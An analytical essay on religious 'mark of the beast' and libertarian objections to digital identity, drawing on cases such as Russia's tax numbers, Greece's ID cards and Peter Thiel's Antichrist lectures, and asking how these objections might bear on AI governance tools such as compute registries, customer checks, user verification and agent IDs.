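# Religious and libertarian resistance to digital identity, and what it means for AI governance

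## What digital identity is, and which AI rules depend on it

Digital identity means the electronic records and credentials used to recognise a person or organisation, or to prove something about them. Examples include a bank login, an entry in a national ID database, a driving licence stored on a phone, and a company's tax number. Governments use digital identity to pay benefits and control borders, and businesses use it to open accounts, check ages and stop fraud.

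Some Christians oppose digital identity because they connect compulsory identification with the "mark of the beast", without which, in the Book of Revelation, no one may buy or sell. Other opponents, many of them libertarians, object that identity systems give governments and companies too much power to watch people and shut them out. Both groups have fought national ID schemes and now fight central banks' plans for digital money.

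Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would work only if someone can identify the company that rents a large amount of computing power, the person who uses a powerful model, or whoever is behind an AI agent (an AI system that acts on someone's behalf). These proposals could meet the same resistance as digital identity if the older objections to it also apply to them. Whether they apply depends a good deal on what exactly a rule requires, and "identity" can mean several different things.

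The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a digital identity as the attribute, or set of attributes, that singles out one subject in a given context, and the subject is always a human being. NIST points out that one human being can have several digital identities, and that an online service can recognise an account without knowing who is behind it. AI proposals need a wider definition, because many of them concern companies, data centres or software. Lawyers call a human being a natural person, and a company or other organisation that can hold rights and duties a legal person.

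### Buying a drink

Pubs and shops in England and Wales have been able to accept digital proof of age for alcohol since 15 September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Digital proof-of-age goes live for alcohol sales* (2026). Before that, proof of age had to carry a physical security feature, such as a hologram or ultraviolet mark, which ruled out anything on a phone.

A customer can still prove their age by handing over a driving licence. The seller checks that the customer is over 18, that the licence belongs to them and that it is genuine. *Using a digital identity to buy alcohol safely and securely* (2024), from the British government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), points out that the licence also reveals the customer's name, sex, current address and exact date of birth. A digital proof might disclose only that the customer is over 18 and is the rightful user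 of the proof.

Getting to that smaller disclosure takes several steps, and they are easy to run together.

The customer first has to register with a digital verification service, usually a private company with a phone app. NIST treats "registration" as a synonym for enrolment, in which the service checks an applicant's identity, opens an account and links it to a way of logging back in. In the alcohol case, the customer shows the service an original document and scans their face, and the service matches the scan to the photograph on the document.

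Identification means establishing which particular person or organisation one is dealing with. The service does this during that set-up, when it reads the document and confirms that the applicant is the person named in it. Identification need not happen again at the bar.

Authentication means checking that a returning party is the same one as before. When the customer opens the app at the bar, it authenticates them by matching their face scan to the one from registration. Authentication does not require a legal name. A discussion forum, for example, can authenticate a member by a made-up name and a password without identifying them.

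The app then shares only one fact, that the customer is over 18. This is an attribute proof, which shows something about a person without revealing who they are. The seller's equipment might scan a QR code or use the same short-range radio as a contactless payment, and it checks with the verification service that the proof is genuine. Staff may not rely on just looking at the screen. OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) explains that convincing copies of documents and apps have become easy to make.

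So the seller learns very little, but the verification service knows much more because it saw the document. Business Quarter notes that a digital check can also leave an audit trail, unlike a glance at a plastic card, and that businesses will need to find out who stores what data and for how long. To prove an attribute to one party, people often have to identify themselves to another. Whether that counts as privacy depends on how much they trust the party that identifies them, and on whether it can see where they use their proofs.

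Some age checks, such as age estimation software that guesses a person's age from their face, don't require an intermediary to know the person's name. OfDIA states that age estimation cannot meet the certification standard and that sellers may not use it under the new alcohol rules, even as a test. The British system therefore gives the customer privacy from the seller but still requires an identified account somewhere.

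"Registration" can mean opening an account for a person, but it can also mean putting something on an official list, and this second sense matters more for AI. The verification services, for example, are on a public government register of companies that have passed an independent audit. Proposals to register AI chips or data centres mostly use the word in this second sense.

OfDIA's *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026) says the new system is optional for both sellers and customers, and passports and driving licences remain valid. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group that campaigns against surveillance, called it "helpful" to have several ways to prove one's identity, but urged the government to ensure that digital ID does not become a requirement in practice. That worry is a version of what critics call function creep, the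 spread of an identity system beyond its original purposes.

### Customer checks and central bank money

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers before serving them. The rules are most developed for banks. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, US law requires banks to have a programme for identifying customers, assess the risk each one poses, scrutinise the riskier ones more closely, keep monitoring customers, and report suspicious activity to the government. When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

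A central bank digital currency, or CBDC, is digital money that, like a banknote, is a direct liability of the central bank. Most money today is already digital, but the balance in an ordinary bank account is a debt that a commercial bank owes its customer. A retail CBDC is one that the public can hold, while a wholesale one is for banks. Cash changes hands without any record of who paid whom, but a retail CBDC generally needs accounts or electronic wallets, so its designers have to decide whether each wallet carries a name and who can see the payments. They can choose lighter identity checks for wallets that hold small sums. The argument over CBDCs is largely about whether governments would stick to such choices.

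### Three tools for governing AI

A compute registry is an official record of who owns or uses large amounts of AI computing power ("compute"), or of large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. It identifies a company or a data centre. It addresses the risk that someone trains a dangerously capable system without any government knowing, or in breach of an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips are good to track because AI development requires them and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

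Proposals differ in what they would record. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start with chip makers reporting how many advanced chips they produce and where they send them. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes two bills that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the United States in July 2026. One would create a public registry of frontier models, the most capable ones, and require providers to register a model before putting it on the market. The other would make data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more disclose their electricity and water use, whether or not they run AI. Only the first is aimed at the dangers of AI, but both put the duty on firms. King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

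Customer checks by cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are closely related to the registry. Egan and Heim want know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The customer would normally be a company, but the checks could still collect data on individuals. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home address, date and place of birth, nationality and government ID number of the company's key personnel and beneficial owners.

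User verification means checking a person's identity, age or nationality before they can use an AI model or some of its abilities. Its main purpose is to reduce misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though age checks are meant to protect children. A check on age or nationality alone could in principle reveal only that fact to the AI company. If the check is meant to let investigators trace a user later, someone has to identify that user.

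An agent ID is an identifier attached to an AI agent so that others can tell which agent they are dealing with. Without one, an agent could do damage and nobody would know whom to investigate, or whom to contact to shut it down. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of that one plane. The proposed ID combines a unique string of characters with information such as safety certificates or past incidents. It refers to one running copy of a system, roughly a single chat session, rather than to the whole product. It need not identify the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The paper suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent operates critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government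 authorities should be able to see it.

| Tool | Party identified | Who holds the record | Must it name a natural person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute registry | Company or data centre | Government or an international body; the cloud provider in the case of customer checks | Not for chips or buildings; yes for a company's owners under the proposed customer checks |
| User verification | Human user | AI company or an outside verification service | Yes if the check is on identity; not necessarily to the AI company if it is on age or nationality |
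| Agent ID | Software agent | Usually the company that runs the agent | Usually not; possibly in high-stakes uses |

The last column probably matters most for whether the older objections apply. Those objections are mainly about human beings, and companies already have to register with the state to exist.

### How opposition limits a rule

Opponents sometimes defeat a rule. In 2010 Britain scrapped its national identity card scheme after two parties that had campaigned against the cards formed a new government.

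More often they get the rule redesigned, as happened with the British government's next attempt. In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make a digital ID compulsory for anyone wanting to work in the country (Roberts, 2026, *The problem with digital-IDs*), but voluntary uses of digital identity, such as the alcohol checks, went ahead.

An exemption leaves the rule in place for everyone except the objectors. For almost thirty years, until 2003, the Canadian province of Alberta issued driving licences without a photograph to people with religious objections to being photographed.

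People who avoid a rule don't need anyone to grant them a concession. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their money across days and accounts to stay under the limit. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers with something to hide to do the same by splitting a large computing project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Many of the bank customers who split their money were presumably hiding crimes rather than objecting on principle, so avoidance is weak evidence of religious or political resistance.

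### Who objects

"Religious" and "libertarian" describe kinds of argument, and one person can hold both. A Baptist may fear that a cashless economy would prepare the way for the mark of the beast and also think, on purely political grounds, that the state has no business recording what people buy. Readers of a petition against digital ID cannot tell which of these beliefs, if either, motivated a particular signatory.

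The British campaign of 2025 shows how mixed the opposition can be. Roberts reports that almost three million people signed a petition against the government's plan, and that politicians from across the political spectrum opposed it, along with Amnesty International, Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch. Roberts, a researcher who has studied digital ID in ten African countries, emphasizes that more than 1.5 million people in Britain have no smartphone, and that a compulsory scheme requiring one would shut them out of work. Many people who want a larger state would accept that argument, because it is about equality.

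The labels also don't predict what a particular believer or libertarian thinks. Many Christians read the beast of Revelation as the Roman Empire, or as idolatrous power in any age, and carry an identity card without objection. Many libertarians object only to compulsion by the state. They think a bar, a bank or an AI company may ask its customers for whatever it likes, as long as they can go elsewhere.

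Opposing an ID card is also different from opposing an AI rule. The three million signatures concerned a scheme for workers in Britain and do not show what the signatories think about a register of data centres. Some religious and libertarian critics have spoken about AI rules directly, and their statements are more direct evidence than even a close analogy with ID cards.

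## The mark of the beast objection

Christians who link digital identity to the mark of the beast rely mainly on six verses in the Book of Revelation, a New Testament book that consists mostly of visions. In chapter 13 a beast rules over every nation, and a second beast makes people worship the first. The second beast also makes everyone, "both small and great, rich and poor, free and slave", take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody may buy or sell without it. The mark is the first beast's name or the number of its name, which verse 18 gives as 666. In chapter 14 an angel says that anyone who worships the beast and its image and receives the mark will drink the wine of God's wrath and have no rest from torment. Many Christians identify the beast with the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom they expect at the end of the world.

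Theologians call beliefs about the end of the world eschatology, so this is an eschatological objection. Its steps are:

1. Revelation foretells a real mark that people will one day need in order to buy and sell.
2. The technology in question is that mark, or prepares the way for it.
3. Anyone who accepts the mark loses their salvation.
4. So a Christian must refuse the technology, whatever it costs.

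### Testing the argument

Not all Christians expect a future mark. Preterist readers think most of Revelation is about its author's own time, under the Roman Empire. They point out that the Hebrew letters of "Nero Caesar", which double as numerals, add up to 666, and that another spelling gives 616, the number in some early manuscripts. The ban on buying and selling may then refer to coins with the emperor's image, or to trade guilds that expected members to honour the emperor as a god. On this reading, an ID card is at most a parallel to what the passage describes.

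Some readers interpret the mark as a symbol of loyalty. Their best evidence comes a few lines later, in Revelation 14:1, where 144,000 followers of the Lamb have God's name written on their foreheads. Hardly anyone expects that name to be a visible tattoo. If it stands for belonging to God, the mark presumably stands for belonging to the beast.

Futurists, who think these events are still to come, answer that the prophecy describes a power greater than Rome's. *Is a Central Bank Digital Currency the Mark of the Beast?*, from the American prophecy ministry Endtime Ministries in June 2026, makes this case by stressing that the beast has authority over all nations. A preterist can reply that visions exaggerate, and that Revelation opens by announcing things that must happen soon. Telling a futurist that most scholars read the beast as Rome is unlikely to end the argument.

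The argument that the text refers to a particular technology is weaker, and many who expect a future mark reject it. Endtime Ministries rejects it outright because Scripture never names a technology, though it thinks CBDCs show how a government could one day control everybody's buying and selling. *Are Digital IDs the Mark of the Beast?*, from the Seventh-day Adventist ministry Amazing Facts, says digital ID is not the mark. Adventists keep Saturday as the Sabbath, and Amazing Facts expects the mark to appear in compulsory Sunday observance. It still thinks governments will likely use digital ID to enforce economic penalties against people who keep the Sabbath.

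Both ministries also hold that nobody can take the mark by accident. The angel's warning links receiving the mark with worshipping the beast, so filling in a form or opening an account does not count as taking it. This is probably the most useful reply, because it works even for someone who expects a literal mark. But objectors can point out that the second beast deceives people, who may not notice when paperwork becomes allegiance to the beast. Konstantin Gordeyev, who campaigned against Russian tax numbers, told a church commission in 2001 that people feared one step would draw them gradually into a global system and "they will not be able to stop", according to Christianity Today's *Russian Church Reassures Members Who Fear Codes Signify ‘The Beast’* (2001).

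Believers also don't need to be certain that something is the mark to refuse it whatever the consequences. Amazing Facts quotes a parent applying for state benefits who testified that finger imaging "may be" the mark, and that taking the mark would mean "damnation to my eternal soul". If the loss is eternal, even a small chance of it outweighs a job or a benefit payment. But a great many things have a small chance of being the mark, including coins and supermarket packaging. Resistance can also cause spiritual harm. Some Russian priests denied communion to parishioners who had applied for a tax number, which is also a grave matter for an Orthodox believer.

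### Three strengths of the claim

People who invoke the mark may mean that a technology is the mark, that it is a forerunner of the mark, or that it gets people used to obeying. The compromises they would accept depend on which they mean.

Someone who thinks an ID card is the mark of the beast cannot accept it on any terms, so the only acceptable outcomes are abolition, a personal exemption or avoidance. Privacy protections such as encryption and strict deletion rules do not help, because the objection is to accepting the mark, not to what anyone learns from it. A digital proof of age, for example, can hide a customer's name from the seller. But Revelation 13 describes a mark without which nobody may buy, and an anonymous token could fit that description as well as one with a name on it.

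Someone who sees digital identity as a forerunner of the mark can use the technology today and still campaign against it. In 2001 Archbishop Vikentiy of Yekaterinburg said it was too early to talk about the seal of the Antichrist, but that believers did not want to take "even the first steps into that system". Privacy protection has some value to people with this view because it can limit what a future ruler could do with the system, as can keeping cash and paper documents. But a person who expects a hostile world government has little reason to trust a legal safeguard that such a government could repeal.

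The claim about obedience can also apply to things that identify nobody, such as face masks. During the first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic, *It Won't Be That Hard to Get People to Accept the Mark* (Daniels, 2020) compared wearing a mask with accepting the mark of the beast and with compliance under the Nazis. For people who argue this way, the obvious remedy is a real choice to say no, because a compulsory scheme would still train people to comply even if its privacy were perfect.

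Religious objectors could make all three claims about identity checks on the users of an AI model, especially if people came to need AI to work or trade. They would have less reason to object to a register of data centres, which gives individuals nothing to accept or refuse. Both points are inferences from the logic of the objection, since these believers were talking about cards, money and masks.

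### From Social Security numbers to digital ID

By the 1970s some American parents were refusing Social Security numbers for their children because they thought the number was, or might become, the mark of the beast. A few went to court. *The Beast Computer in Brussels*, by the folklorist Panchenko (2017), describes a wave of apocalyptic expectation among American evangelicals in that decade. Low-budget films such as *A Thief in the Night* helped spread it. Some believers watched the European Common Market closely because the beast of Revelation has ten horns and Greece was about to become the tenth member. They also feared television and later computers, and many read George Orwell's *1984* as a forecast.

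In 1972 the Pentecostal preacher David Wilkerson produced one of the films, *The Rapture*, in which a giant computer in Brussels called "the Beast" controls world trade by tracking everyone through invisible numbers on the forehead or hand. Within months, evangelical networks were reporting the computer as real, and the story then spread around the world, according to *The Beast Computer of Brussels*. Mary Stewart Relfe, an American Protestant writer, connected the same computer with the approaching end times in a 1981 book on the "666 system", according to Window on Eurasia (2016).

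Critics saw 666 in standard retail barcodes, and people could check the claim on their own groceries. Each barcode has three pairs of thin lines that look like the pattern for the digit 6. These lines only separate the barcode's parts and, as Christianity Today explained in a 2001 article, have no numerical meaning.

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, the small transmitters in passports, toll passes and pet implants, seemed to match the text more closely. People who experimented with implants usually put them in the hand, and some chips held payment details. When a Wisconsin company offered in 2017 to pay for implants for employees who wanted them, more than 100 one-star reviews appeared on its Google listing, many of them calling the practice a sin. *Spychips*, a bestselling book on RFID and surveillance, also came out in a version for evangelicals with added passages on Revelation,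 according to an article in The Conversation about the episode.

During the pandemic, some Christians applied the verses to vaccines, and others attacked the digital passes that governments used to control movement. The British government's 2025 plan for a compulsory digital ID revived the claim, and Amazing Facts quotes a user of the social network X who expected the ID to become a chip in the hand. Similar fears have appeared in Rwanda, Fiji, Namibia and the Indian state of Mizoram. The investor Peter Thiel has used the Antichrist in an argument about global AI regulation, but he worries about world government rather than a mark.

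The technology suspected of being the mark has changed every decade or so, and earlier candidates became ordinary without anyone having to worship the beast. This history counts heavily against the claim that any given technology is the mark, but it does little to weaken the claim that these technologies are forerunners of the mark, because a believer can treat each new system as one more step toward it.

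### The Russian tax number

In Russia the objection grew into a threat of schism. The state had started giving taxpayers an individual number, the INN, and the application form carried a barcode. Verkhovsky (2003), in *Radical Orthodox Anti-Globalism in 1999-2002*, traces the campaign to 1998, when Archimandrite Tikhon Shevkunov, who ran a Moscow monastery with a large publishing house, began warning that barcodes contained the number 666, an idea he got from Greek Christians. In the autumn of 1999 the campaign turned against the INN, and hundreds of parishioners, monks and abbots signed petitions.

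By 2001 the campaigners argued that the barcode contained 666, that a lifelong number would displace a person's Christian name, and that uniform computer records would lead to total control. They also feared that Russia's records would join a world system run by evil powers, whom some identified with Jewish leaders. Verkhovsky found that antisemitic conspiracy theories were widespread among the fundamentalists who drove the campaign.

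The argument about names depends on the role of an Orthodox Christian's baptismal name, which links them to a patron saint and is the name others use when praying for them. *In the Beginning Was the Word… and in the End the Number?* (Knorre and Murashova, 2021) quotes Valery Filimonov calling a state insurance number "a digital name". Filimonov, who founded a movement for the right to live without such numbers, also regards biometrics as a desecration of God's image in human beings, because only God may know a person completely. Others cite King David, whom God punished for counting his people. These arguments don't depend on Revelation 13, so a Christian who thinks the beast was Nero could still object to being given a number.

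On 7 March 2000, the Holy Synod, the church's governing body between councils, tried to calm people. It denied that the INN was the seal of the Antichrist and criticised priests who were withholding communion. It said no external sign harms a person spiritually unless it results from "a conscious betrayal of Christ", according to Christianity Today's *For Many Russian Christians Bar Codes Signal Coming of the Antichrist* (2000). But by Verkhovsky's account, the Synod also repeated the claim that barcodes contain 666 and asked the government for another system. Sergei Chapnin, who edited an Orthodox internet magazine, complained that the statement gave the matter too much prominence.

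After a lull, the campaign returned on a larger scale in the autumn of 2000. The Tax Ministry changed the application form after talks with the church, but opposition kept growing. Altering the suspicious sign could not satisfy people who now objected to the number itself. Vsevolod Chaplin, a senior church official, had suggested that the state allocate numbers without an application, which would lift part of the moral burden from worried Christians. This would help those who thought it was a sin to ask for the number, but would offer little to those who thought the danger lay in having one. Verkhovsky notes that tax offices did assign numbers to people without their knowledge, and that objectors then had no way to get rid of them.

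Archimandrite Ioann Krestyankin, an elderly conservative monk with great authority among believers, did much to change opinion. In a video appeal recorded in January 2001, he asked what state had ever been without secret surveillance and said that nothing prevents a believer from seeking salvation. Shevkunov and several other leaders of the campaign sided with him, partly because they saw disobedience to President Putin as unpatriotic.

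On 19 and 20 February the church's Theological Commission denied that barcodes or tax numbers had any apocalyptic meaning. Patriarch Alexei II then wrote a message for churches to read out on 11 March. He said that taking the number was "a citizen's free choice" and not a matter of doctrine, and that nobody could lose salvation through something external "without our personal participation". He warned that people who urged others to refuse were undermining church unity, but he did not call them heretics.

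The state made concessions too. The tax minister, Gennady Bukayev, promised that only businesspeople and organisations would need an INN. In September 2001 the ministry and the state savings bank ordered everyone to quote the number when paying taxes and fines, but revoked the order on 24 December after negotiations with the church. Sympathetic members of parliament also helped defeat a bill on identity documents that provided for personal codes. Verkhovsky still thinks the objectors had very little influence on the state overall. The more lasting concessions came through the church leadership, which wanted to avoid conflict and had regular access to officials.

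The remaining radicals then turned against the church. They rallied outside the Patriarchate in December 2001, and the Patriarch responded that the problem had no substance and that someone may have bought the objectors. This was harsh, since many of them were plainly frightened.

Knorre and Murashova found that the hierarchy's statements led campaigners to stop calling the number the stamp of the Antichrist and start calling it a step towards the stamp. Campaigners also relied more on the argument about names, which the church had not condemned. By the late 2010s they were increasingly using the language of human rights, and one priest quoted Benjamin Franklin on liberty and safety to oppose the pandemic's digital passes. The church's answer moved people to a weaker claim, but it did not end the opposition.

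Since then the church has defended the right to refuse while rejecting the reason many people give for it. In 2013 its bishops declared that forcing electronic registration on believers who prefer traditional methods was discriminatory. The church repeated the plea to the authorities in 2015, as OrthoChristian's *The Church calls upon the authorities not to discriminate* records. In 2022 Patriarch Kirill asked the speaker of the lower house to protect people who do not want to give the state their biometric data, according to Meduza's *Russian Patriarch Kirill urges State Duma to uphold ‘fundamental right’* (2022).

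### Greece's new identity cards

Greek Christians, who supplied some of the Russian arguments, are now in a similar dispute. In 1997 their church asked the government not to ratify the Schengen agreement because of the passports that came with it, but parliament ratified the agreement by a narrow majority.

The current dispute is over a new identity card and a lifelong personal number. The number will gradually replace a citizen's identity card, tax and social security numbers. In April 2025 the abbots and representatives of all twenty monasteries of Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in northern Greece, asked the responsible minister in a letter to make the number voluntary. They noted that European Union directives do not require such a number. The Union of Orthodox Journalists' *Athonite Holy Community appeals to Greek authorities over digital ID system* reproduces the letter.

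The Permanent Holy Synod of the Church of Greece disagreed with the monks, saying in a statement of 13 June 2025 that the number raises no theological reservation (Protothema, *The Holy Synod on the Personal Number*, 2025). Officials will still ask for people's names, and the new number replaces three that Greeks already have. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks having a number is wrong in itself, but a weaker one to people who fear control, because the decree also aims to connect the state's separate registers.

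Metropolitan Nektarios of Corfu attacked the decision within days for its "profound theological failure". OrthoChristian's *Greek bishop challenges Holy Synod’s approval of national personal ID number* (2025) summarises his letter, in which he argued that the Synod had ignored the possibility of universal control and depersonalisation, and that only the full assembly of bishops could decide such a question. He based his case on freedom of conscience and on the human person as the image of God. A group of abbots made the forerunner argument in November, calling the card "yet another step" that may lead humanity towards a nightmare in OrthoChristian's *Announcement of Holy Monasteries and Holy Hesychasteria* (2025).

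In October 2025, the Greek government still required the personal number for anyone getting a new identity card, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Extension for the issuance of the Personal Number through myinfo application* (2025). Clergy and lay people were still protesting in September 2026, when they rallied in central Athens with crucifixes, icons and banners, as reported in iefimerida's *Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας για τις νέες ταυτότητες χθες στην Αθήνα* (2026).

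A group of Greek career officers and non-commissioned officers faced a deadline of 2 August 2026 to accept new military identity cards with a chip. They wrote to the Metropolitan of Kythira to ask whether the church's tradition of pastoral leniency allowed them to take the card under compulsion, to protect their families, or whether conscience required them to refuse and give up their careers, even if the Synod would not recognise them as persecuted for the faith. He called the letter heart-rending in his reply, which appears in Ορθόδοξος Τύπος's *Σεβ. Κυθήρων* (2026). He sought an exemption rather than an end to the cards, complaining that the state excuses Jehovah's Witnesses from armed service on grounds of conscience and asking why it could not offer Orthodox soldiers another means of identification.

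### How common the objection is

The belief that a number can do spiritual harm also exists outside Christianity. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1986, Stephen Roy, a Native American of Abenaki descent, objected that a Social Security number would rob his young daughter's spirit. His belief is closer to the Orthodox concern about names than to Revelation, and a single case does not show how many people share it.

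Belief in the end times is easier to measure, at least in the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 American adults in April 2022, 39% said that humanity was living in the end times, as did 63% of evangelical Protestants. However, only 10% of all respondents thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime, so many people seem to use "end times" fairly loosely. Neither question measures how many people would refuse an ID, or how many associate one with the mark.

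In early 2001 Valentina Kazakova of the Russian Tax Ministry said that about 1% of Russians had so far refused the tax number. Christianity Today put regular churchgoers at between 2% and 4% of the population. If every refuser had been a regular churchgoer, refusers would have made up a quarter to a half of that group, but Kazakova's figure does not separate religious refusals from others.

Low take-up is a much poorer guide. In July 2026 Ανδρώνης (2026), a columnist who opposes the Greek cards, claimed in *Ηλεκτρονικές Ταυτότητες* that six in ten Greeks were ignoring the requirement to get one. Many of them may just have put off going to the police station. Ανδρώνης also points out that the prime minister took almost three years to get his card.

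## The Antichrist argument against global AI regulation

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, also worries about the Antichrist. While the monks of Mount Athos object to a number that every Greek must have, Thiel fears a world government, which he thinks people could end up with by trying to protect themselves from dangerous technologies such as AI.

Thiel is a Protestant who calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", according to *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Reason had obtained recordings of four private lectures he gave in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He gave four more in Rome in March 2026. He has also written two essays with Sam Wolfe for the American religious journal First Things, but these are mostly about novels and theologians,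 and he is much more direct about AI when he speaks.

### How fear could lead to a world state

Thiel starts from two old stories about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but neither author explains how. Thiel suggested an answer in an interview recorded in October 2024 for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. In his view, people have known since 1945 that weapons could destroy everything, and people who are frightened enough will accept an authority they would otherwise refuse. The Antichrist would therefore take power by talking constantly about Armageddon, the last battle in Revelation, which Thiel uses as a name for any global catastrophe.

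His examples are secular. The message of the 1946 film *One World or None* was that viewers would die unless the United Nations controlled atomic energy worldwide. In a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists effective global governance and policing among the things humanity would need to survive if some new technology made mass destruction easy.

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone anywhere from programming a forbidden AI. He compared a world state to "East Germany with no escape". No outside power would be left to check it, and he expects its taxes to be high because people could no longer move to a country with lower ones.

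The biblical part of the argument comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel treats those words as the Antichrist's slogan. He sees nothing wrong with peace or safety, but thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is the end of the world. He therefore expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian. In Rome he described a technocratic administrator who gains global power by promising to manage AI, climate or nuclear risk, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *THIEL TAKES HIS ANTICHRIST ROADSHOW TO ROME* (2026).

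In Thiel's argument, people who campaign for global limits on technology may serve the Antichrist without meaning to. In San Francisco he called Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, "legionnaires of the Antichrist". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel regards such people as naive rather than wicked. Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations thought Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

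Thiel does not deny that AI is dangerous, but he told the Hoover Institution that a society without growth would be even more dangerous, because people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would become nastier and their governments more authoritarian. The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* reports that in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel asked people who talk about existential risks to include a one-world state among them. He thinks this risk deserves the most worry because hardly anyone worries about it. That is a decent reason to give a one-world state more thought, but it does not make one more likely than the other dangers.

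Thiel and Wolfe's first essay, *Voyages to the End of the World* in *First Things*, makes the case through fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the terrified superpowers form a world government. The essay recasts "One world or none?" as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and says that a Christian should answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies. The new wording matters to Thiel because the original makes "one world" sound like the sensible choice.

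The second essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, is about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only in a list of dangers that frighten the young. Thiel and Wolfe raise the theory that Pope Francis is an Antichrist figure but drop it, arguing that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Some coverage wrongly said that the essay cast Francis in that role.

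### Tax treaties and hidden money

Thiel thinks part of the machinery already exists. In his third San Francisco lecture he described an "Antichrist-like system" of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, by a journalist who is hostile to him and obtained the transcripts, has longer extracts. Thiel complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". He blamed the Patriot Act (the American security law of 2001), the erosion of Swiss bank secrecy, and the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments learn what their residents hold abroad. He also pointed out that most international payments depend on one messaging network, SWIFT.

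According to Reason, Thiel connected this loss of financial freedom with the verses in Revelation 13 about buying and selling. This is the closest he comes to the mark of the beast objection, and the two are similar in that a person whom every bank must refuse can hardly trade. But he objects to the reach of the system and does not say that opening a bank account endangers anyone's soul.

### A registry that names nobody

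Someone persuaded by Thiel has reason to object to a list of AI chips and data centres if the body that keeps it can stop a computation anywhere in the world. The objection is to that body's authority, so it applies even if the list names no one. People who fear only the mark of the beast have little reason to object to such a list. Thiel was talking about global control of AI in general, so applying his argument to registries is an inference.

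The usual concessions would do little to ease the fear of a world state. Encryption and anonymous credentials protect people from being recognised, but they don't limit the state's power. A religious exemption would still leave the exempt Christian living under that state. A better answer would be to limit the authority itself, for example by letting each country keep its own register, allowing governments to withdraw from the treaty, and giving international inspectors no power to issue orders.

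Thiel told the Hoover Institution that ending globalisation altogether was hardly possible, and that countries should perhaps have trade treaties as long as people who don't believe in free trade negotiate them. By the same logic, he might tolerate an AI treaty that sceptics had negotiated line by line. But each limit the sceptics won would also weaken the treaty. A government that is free to leave, for example, could host a training run that everyone else has banned.

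### Objections and replies

Most AI rules are national and don't create a world government. Senator Warner's two bills, for example, would bind companies in the United States and give nobody power over Chinese laboratories. But national AI rules could still spread, as financial rules did in the system Thiel describes when he complains about taxes. That system grew out of national laws and agreements between governments, without a vote by any world parliament, until Americans with money had nowhere left to put it out of reach of taxes.

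But the example also weakens Thiel's argument. By his own account, the United States stays out of the Common Reporting Standard, so at least one country was able to refuse. Nuclear weapons are a better test, because in 1946 many people thought the choice was one world or none. Governments instead agreed on treaties and inspections, and international inspectors have checked nuclear material for decades without a world state following. Thiel could take this as support for answering "Neither", but it is still evidence that international control of a dangerous technology can stay limited.

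The claim about keystrokes is weaker than it sounds. A regulator could track chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and inspect a few hundred very large data centres without watching what everyone types. Thiel could answer that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If a dangerous model could one day run on ordinary machines, a regulator would have to watch many more of them. How intrusive effective control must be therefore depends partly on technology and may change.

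The argument also seems too broad. Vaccination campaigns, air traffic control and fire brigades all offer safety to people who are afraid, and hardly anybody suspects them of preparing for the Antichrist. Thiel can reply that he objects only when the promise of safety comes with worldwide power that nobody can escape. But that much narrower argument would not apply to most existing AI rules.

Christians have also been wrong about the Antichrist many times. Thiel and Wolfe's list of past suspects includes Nero, several popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that Nero and Napoleon can be "types" of the Antichrist, early examples of a pattern, so he does not need any of them to have been the real one. Believers reason the same way when they call a barcode a forerunner of the mark of the beast. In both cases, almost nothing could count as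 evidence against the claim.

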